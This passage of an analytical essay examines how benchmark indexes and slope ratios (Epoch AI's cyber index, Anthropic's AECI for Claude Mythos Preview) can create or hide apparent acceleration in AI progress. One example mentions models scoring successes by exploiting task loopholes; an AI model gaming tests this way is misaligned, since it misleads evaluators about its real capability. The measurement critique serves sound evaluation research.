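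Epoch AI reported testing one of its data decisions, ExploitGym's cap, and found that the results did not depend on it as long as it was at least 50%. This is unsurprising, because both leading models scored far below 50%. The gap in log-odds between Mythos Preview (157 successes) and GPT-5.5 (120 successes) is 0.32 with no cap, 0.35 with a cap of 65% and 0.39 with a cap of 50%.

The CyberGym cap could matter more, because the best scores are close to it. Suppose one model scores 74% and another 83%. The gap between them is 0.67 in log-odds with a cap of 95%, but it would be 1.82 if the true ceiling were 85%. Epoch AI suspected that its cap was too high and that the benchmark was essentially saturated, but it did not report results with a lower cap.

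Epoch AI also checked with the organizations that ran the tests. Irregular confirmed that different developers' scores on its CyScenarioBench were comparable. XBOW's results stayed in the index even though Epoch AI could not confirm further details about them.

Epoch AI did not report how the result would change under its other decisions. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four benchmarks, and three of them depend on untested choices:

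- **ExploitBench:** Taking the better of two variants raises scores, especially for models whose results vary a lot. Epoch AI took Mythos Preview's results from the benchmark's website and the other models' from the full run data, so the rule may not have affected them equally.
- **AISI's ranges:** Some scores came from a chart, and omitting the "Cooling Tower" completions probably understated Mythos Preview.
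- **Smart contracts:** The score of 100% rests on a remark, not a published table.

These choices push the estimate in different directions, so they don't suggest that the 7-month lead is too high or too low. But the published interval may not include the uncertainty they add. In the current version of the index, Epoch AI calculates intervals partly by drawing random samples of each model's scores and refitting its ability, which shows how much the estimate depends on which benchmarks the model took. A cap that is wrong in every sample doesn't widen the interval. Refitting the index with each decision reversed, and with each of the four benchmarks left out, would show how much each one affects the lead.

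The index also covers only part of hacking, mostly how well models exploit vulnerabilities. In June, no unsaturated benchmark existed for finding vulnerabilities in source code. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. Epoch AI noted that the increase might reflect greater spending on the search, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. On curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. A large lead on the index is therefore weak evidence of an equally large lead in finding vulnerabilities.

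ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks that separated the models in June, is no longer useful at the frontier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on it, so the model's position on the index has to come from harder tests.

### Does a point always mean the same amount of progress?

To claim that progress has sped up, we need both a correct ranking of models and a scale with equal units, where a gain of 10 points represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale. Degrees Celsius have this property. Epoch AI says its index does too, at least in theory, so going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150, and a change in slope should indicate faster or slower progress.

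Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. In the index, the size of a unit depends on the curve the analyst chose to relate ability to scores. With the usual S-shaped curve, going from 50% to 73% is a gain of 1 unit, and so is going from 73% to 88%. With a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%, the second gain is about two thirds the size of the first. Scores that rise this way over two years therefore show steady progress on the first scale and a slowdown on the second. The data can't easily settle which curve is right, because both fitted about equally well when Ho and colleagues tried them.

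Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem in itself. Benchmarks of different difficulty overlap, so the choice affects small gaps between models more than the broad trend. A greater concern is that benchmarks change along with the models. If progress were slowing but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, scores could keep rising as fast as before. Distinguishing this from steady progress requires assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores can only rank the models, not measure how far apart they are.

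The mix of skills that benchmarks test can also shift. Lewis notes that the index's apparent acceleration in 2024 coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, but also with many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The new benchmarks' slopes were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. Newer models might therefore seem to improve faster partly because the tests had shifted towards skills they were good at. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the same pattern would appear if the new benchmarks were better at telling models apart and the fit had handled them correctly.

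Test designers face a similar difficulty when they join tests for different school years into one scale. Depending on the method, children's learning seems to speed up or slow down with age, and the data give little evidence of which is true.

Even a perfect set of benchmarks would not fully answer the objection. If every benchmark had the same slope, a unit would have a clear meaning, because a one-unit increase would multiply a model's odds of success on every task by the same amount. But the unit would still measure success on benchmark tasks, and doubling the odds of solving a hacking exercise need not double the harm an attacker could do.

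The choice of scale can decide whether a trend seems to accelerate. Ho and colleagues found that time horizons rise roughly exponentially with their ability estimates, so their trend of 0.55 units of ability a year multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 each year. A one-hour horizon would grow to 7.6 hours after one year and 58 hours after two. Ability rises by the same amount each year, but the horizon gains more than seven times as many hours in the second year as in the first. Lewis points out that if hours were the true measure of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which more than doubled the horizon, would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined.

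### What survives without equal units

Many useful comparisons only require models to be ranked in the correct order. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the scores of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Stretching or compressing the scale would move GLM-5.3 and those earlier models together, so the lag would stay the same. The lag can therefore be measured even if a one-point gain means different things at different points on the scale, though it still depends on the choice of benchmarks.

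A model's lead over the trend is less secure, because it depends on how much ability each point represents. Suppose that successive record models, released six months apart, score 130, 137, 144 and 160. The usual gain is 7 points, so the last gain of 16 represents almost 14 months of progress, and the last model is nearly 8 months ahead of trend. But if each point above 144 represents only half as much ability as a point below it, the last gain is equivalent to 8 points, and the lead is less than a month. The models are in the same order on both scales, and an open-weight model that scores 144 when the last model is released is six months behind on either one.

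Epoch AI's figure of 7 months for Mythos Preview is of this second kind, because no earlier model had reached the same level. The best defence of the figure is that it would be misleading only if the scale changed abruptly just at Mythos Preview's level. Lewis's own analysis partly supports this defence. The general index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so its broad shape doesn't depend much on the exact spacing. Lewis also accepts that people can often tell a large gap from a small one without a precise unit. A lead that remained large under several plausible curves would be good evidence of a jump, even if its size in months varied.

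This reply works better for one large jump than for a modest change in speed. For example, a rule that applies when the rate of progress doubles could be met on one reasonable scale but not on another. An analyst who reports such a ratio should name the scale and calculate the ratio on at least one other scale.

Lewis recommends arguing from specific evidence where possible, such as security incidents, insurance premiums and results on particular tests. On ExploitBench, for example, Mythos Preview reached the highest capability in the baseline runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. This comparison doesn't depend on any scale, though it also doesn't measure the difference between the models in months.

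## How these choices create or hide acceleration

Anyone who concludes from a chart of scores that AI progress has sped up relies on three premises. If all three are true, capability grew faster, at least on the tested tasks.

| Premise | What would defeat it |
|---|---|
| Reported scores rose faster than before | Chance, if there are few models or wide error bars; a starting date or breakpoint chosen after seeing the chart; different dating rules for different models |
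| No change of protocol explains the difference | More attempts, a larger budget, a better scaffold, or new tasks or benchmarks in the same period; a fixed protocol that suits recent models better |
| A point means the same improvement everywhere on the scale | Another reasonable scale on which the speed-up disappears |

METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days when it changed its tasks, so the new tasks could explain the apparent speed-up. AISI's estimate fell from 8 months to 4.7, but much of that drop could come from a later starting date. Lewis points out that the same progress looks steady on Epoch AI's index and explosive in hours of time horizon. When two scales disagree like this, it is doubtful that equal steps on each represent equal gains in capability.

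Refuting a premise of the argument that progress accelerated removes support for that conclusion, but it doesn't show that progress was steady. The same choices that can make progress appear to accelerate can also hide a real acceleration.

### A steady rate that looks like an acceleration

Suppose a developer releases six models at equal intervals, and with the same scaffold each would score 0.5 higher in log-odds than the one before. From the fourth release onward, the evaluator uses a better scaffold that raises each score by 1.0.

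| Release | Log-odds with the old scaffold | Reported log-odds | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 12% |
| 2 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 3 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 27% |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |

A straight line fitted to all six reported values has a slope of about 0.76 per release, about 50% steeper than the true rate. An analyst looking for acceleration might fit one line to releases 1–3 and another to releases 3–6. The slopes are 0.5 and 0.8, a ratio of 1.6, even though the true rate never changed.

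The ratio also depends on where the analyst puts the breakpoint. If the second line starts at release 4 instead of release 3, both slopes are 0.5 and the ratio is 1.0. If release 4 ends the first line and also begins the second, the slopes are 0.8 and 0.5, so the ratio is about 0.6 and progress seems to have slowed.

A one-off change distorts the ratio most when it arrives with the newest model. If the evaluator had first used the better scaffold for release 6, the ratio would be 1.6 with a breakpoint at release 3, 2.0 with one at release 4, and 3.0 with one at release 5. A later breakpoint leaves fewer models in the second period to dilute the jump.

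Waiting for more releases helps distinguish a jump from a lasting acceleration. If releases 7 and 8 gain the usual 0.5 each, the ratio for a breakpoint at release 5 falls from 3.0 to 1.6. If the rate had doubled after release 5, the ratio would stay at 2.0. Until release 7 comes out, readers can't tell from the chart alone whether it shows a jump or a lasting acceleration.

### A real acceleration that the scores hide

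Suppose progress really does accelerate, with models gaining 0.5 in log-odds per release up to the third release and 1.0 per release after that. The true slope ratio is 2.0. If the evaluator becomes stricter from the fourth release onward, for example by disqualifying successes that exploit loopholes, and this lowers each later model's score by 1.0, the measured ratio is 1.4. If it lowers each score by 1.5, the measured ratio is 1.1, which shows almost no acceleration.

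A ceiling can have the same effect even when the protocol doesn't change. In the next example, progress accelerates in the same way, but a tenth of the tasks are broken and unsolvable.

| Release | Success rate on working tasks | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% |
| 2 | 62% | 56% |
| 3 | 73% | 66% |
| 4 | 88% | 79% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% |
| 6 | 98% | 88% |

Analysts often convert scores to log-odds so that a ceiling at 100% doesn't flatten the trend. Here the true ceiling is 90%. Lines fitted to the log-odds of the reported scores have slopes of 0.43 and 0.46, a ratio of 1.07. Dividing every score by 0.9 first would restore the ratio to 2.0, but the analyst would have to know about the broken tasks.

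### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to AI doubling the pace of progress. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a slope ratio to look for such a change.

Anthropic started from Epoch AI's method for combining benchmarks and added its own private ones. Its index, the AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic fits all the scores on one scale, but few models and benchmarks connect the internal scores to the external ones. The company therefore warns against comparing AECI values with Epoch AI's. The limited overlap matters less for a trend among Claude models alone, unless the older models' scores come mainly from public benchmarks and the newer models' scores mainly from internal ones.

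To calculate the ratio, Anthropic takes each Claude model's best configuration and drops every model that didn't set a new record. It then chooses a breakpoint, fits a line to each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

*Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post, gives the slopes behind the two extremes:

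| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier slope is almost the same in both rows, so nearly all of the difference comes from the later slope. Whether the pace doubled depends on the breakpoint. The latest breakpoint gives the highest ratio, as in the example where the scaffold changed with the last release. A real acceleration that began with Mythos Preview would also produce this pattern.

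With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the later period contains only two models, announced 61 days apart. The post estimates the gain between them at about 8 points, read by eye from Anthropic's chart, which is 48 points a year, or three times the earlier rate. If Anthropic had announced the second model a month later, the ratio would have been two. A fitted ratio of 4.3 implies a gain larger than 8 points, and the post tentatively attributes the difference to an error in reading the chart.

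### How Anthropic tested the ratio

Anthropic refitted the index without certain families of benchmarks and groups of models, and described the ratio as relatively stable. But it concluded that the size of the bend "varies significantly across dataset and methodological changes". The card doesn't give the ratio for each variation, so readers can't tell which choices matter most.

The company also ran a walk-forward check. For each past release, it refitted the whole index using only the data available on that date. This tests whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears, perhaps because its developer has just added benchmarks on which it does well. If so, a bend at Mythos Preview would be weak evidence of acceleration. The card explains the purpose of the check but doesn't report the results.

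Anthropic says its greatest source of uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. It used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, which it acknowledges is also a selection. Most of them were too easy for the model, which makes its score less certain.

The published error bars cover only part of this uncertainty. They show how much each score varies over 100 refits, each using a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, leaving out a random fifth of the benchmarks changes the result only about half as much as drawing an entirely new set of the same size. Neither procedure would reveal a bias that all of the company's benchmarks share.

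### Whether AI caused the bend

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upward, but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace:

- The people behind the advances it could identify said that they had little help from AI. The company gave outside reviewers more detail but kept it out of the card.
- The slope reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so any AI contribution came from earlier models.
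- In a survey, staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power. The company estimated that the overall pace had less than doubled, and that doubling it this way would take roughly ten times as much uplift.
- Early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself shrank when the company investigated them.

None of these reasons disputes the three premises. They concern a further step, from "capability grew faster" to "AI made it grow faster".

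Outsiders disputed the productivity argument most. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* notes that in a public forecasting model, doubling the pace of progress takes only about an eightfold speed-up in labour, and it urges Anthropic to publish its own model or have others review it. The LessWrong post cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a fourfold speed-up would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. The survey is also weak evidence of the uplift itself, because it was an informal, opt-in poll and METR later told Anthropic that it suspected the answers were too high.

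Anthropic also uses the ratio to argue that if overall progress has not accelerated, AI can't have accelerated it. This argument works only if nothing is hiding an acceleration. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an unreleased model that gained only 1.5 points on the AECI, about a month's progress, but improved greatly on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that the company didn't train this model for a broad range of skills. A model specialized for research could speed up research a lot while barely raising its score on a general index.

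### How outsiders read the jump

A commenter on the LessWrong post quotes a simpler calculation from the card for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic fitted one line, rising 13.6 points a year, to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above it. The post's author thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, and suggested that Anthropic had trained it with more computing power than the trend predicts. If so, the jump would be real, but the faster pace might not continue.

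*How good is Mythos?* used only public scores and found a smaller lead. Mythos Preview was a month or two ahead on many benchmarks and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro. It was on trend or a few weeks ahead on hacking tests, whereas Epoch AI's index of hacking ability put it about seven months ahead.

Estimates of AI progress that seem independent may share their data. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compared outside estimates with Anthropic's chart. The outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch AI's public index, while the chart showed about six months of progress in two months. A reader replied that both were based on Anthropic's own data points. If so, they differ because of how people converted those points or which trend they compared them with, not because separate measurements conflict.

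### What later system cards added

The models released after Mythos Preview could have helped distinguish a one-off jump from a faster trend, but counting only record-setting models discarded some of this evidence. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 scored below Mythos Preview, so they left the ratio unchanged. Excluding them may be justified, since they may belong to a smaller class of model. But under this rule, a series of releases that don't set records can never lower the ratio.

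In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25. On this smaller set, Mythos Preview scored 158.3 and Opus 4.7 scored 154.1. The gap of 4.2 points is close to the 4.5 that the Opus 4.7 card implies, so Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.7 doesn't seem to depend on the evaluations left out.

Claude Mythos 5 set a record AECI of 161.3 in June 2026. The highest score for any version of Mythos Preview was 158.9. The gain of 2.4 points over about two months roughly matches the old pace. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the trend line upward without making it steeper.

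That was weak evidence at the time, because a doubled pace would have raised Mythos 5's score by only about 2.5 points, and its 95% interval extended 4 points on either side. In July, Anthropic reported 162.1 for Claude Opus 5, the first Opus model above the old trend, and called the picture "not conclusive". The score was the highest so far but statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as a non-frontier model and left it out of the slope ratio.

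By September the evidence was stronger. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, and Anthropic called the earlier jump "a one-time event". If the pace had doubled since April, the model would have scored roughly 168 to 172. The top of its 95% interval is 169, so the data fit a jump better than a lasting doubling but don't rule out the latter. A shortage of hard benchmarks could also hold down the newest scores. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic uses this index to judge both whether the previous model sped up development and whether the new one will. An error in the index would therefore affect both judgments.

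Combining scores from different cards would have distorted even this short series. Anthropic refits the index for every report, and the September refit lowered the score for Mythos 5 from 161.3 to 159.5. Mythos 5.1 is 2.5 points ahead of the revised score but only 0.7 ahead of the original. It also appears slightly worse than Opus 5 when compared with the July score for that model, but on the September scores it is 1.3 points ahead.

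### False alarms in simulated data

Ho and colleagues tested whether fitting an index and searching for a bend can detect a known acceleration. They simulated models whose ability grew by 0.55 units a year until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. One typical setup had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They fitted the index to the simulated scores alone, used a computer search to find the breakpoint, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio passed a threshold.

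With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months if all models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a minority did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

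The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated rate never changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled, and the method never misses a doubling, then with a 38% false-alarm rate an alarm raises that chance only to 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, not to prove them.

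These rates don't transfer directly to Anthropic's measurement, which used a few fixed breakpoints and far fewer models. The simulation also included only random errors. It had no scaffold that improved every model after a certain date, as in this section's first example, so the false-alarm rate could be higher in practice.

On real data, the same method found a break in spring 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, which is just below a threshold of 2.

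### Checks before claiming an acceleration

Re-running old models under the new protocol tests whether the protocol explains a change. In the first example, release 3 would score 0.0 with the better scaffold instead of −1.0, which shows that the scaffold produced a one-off gain of 1.0. The evaluator should also re-run release 1, because a scaffold may help weak and strong models by different amounts.

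If the old models are no longer available, the analyst can calculate how large a protocol effect would explain the result. In the example, a scaffold gain of k on releases 4–6 leaves a corrected ratio of 1.6 − 0.6k. A gain of 1.0 removes the acceleration, and a gain of 0.5 reduces the ratio to 1.3. Readers can then judge whether an effect of that size is plausible.

An analyst should also test for a step as well as a bend. One formula allows for both:

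score = a + b · t + J · (s + c · (t − t₀))

Here t₀ is the date of the first model after the suspected change, and J is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The old slope is b, the step size is s, and the change in slope is c. The first example gives b = 0.5, s = 1.0 and c = 0, so all of the apparent acceleration comes from the step. With only one model after the change, t equals t₀ and the term with c is zero, so we can't estimate whether the slope changed. A step can be a real advance in capability, but it doesn't predict faster progress afterwards.

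Leaving out one model or benchmark at a time shows whether the result depends on it. In the example, the ratio is 1.0 without release 3, 1.7 without release 4, 1.6 without release 5 and 2.0 without release 6. Release 3 matters most because it is the only model in the later period with the old scaffold. Removing one of ten similar coding benchmarks will change little, so analysts should also remove similar benchmarks as a group.

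The broadest check is to calculate the trend under every defensible combination of choices and publish all the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes close. It examined four measures of capability: the general index, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and the machine learning benchmark WeirdML. For each, it prepared the data in four ways and fitted eight kinds of curve, which makes 128 combinations. One way kept only record-setting models, another kept all the main numbered releases, and a third filled in the days between records so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

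Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores, mainly over the following six months, and checked whether leaving out any model changed which curve did best. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted best, and the line for reasoning models had a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact rate remained uncertain.

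WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. But it also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other skills.

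This is stronger evidence of an acceleration than a single slope ratio, because it holds across different scales, sets of models and curve shapes. The study didn't vary the protocols used to produce the scores. A fuller version would also repeat each calculation with scores from different scaffolds, token budgets and rules for disqualifying successes, where such scores exist.

The analyst should list the combinations before calculating any of them, then report the whole range and the choices that change it most. If 40 of 60 combinations give a ratio above 2, that doesn't make a doubling 67% likely, because the combinations share data and some are more reasonable than others. But a range that crosses the threshold shows that the answer depends on the analyst's choices, and Anthropic's ratios crossed it with only three breakpoints.
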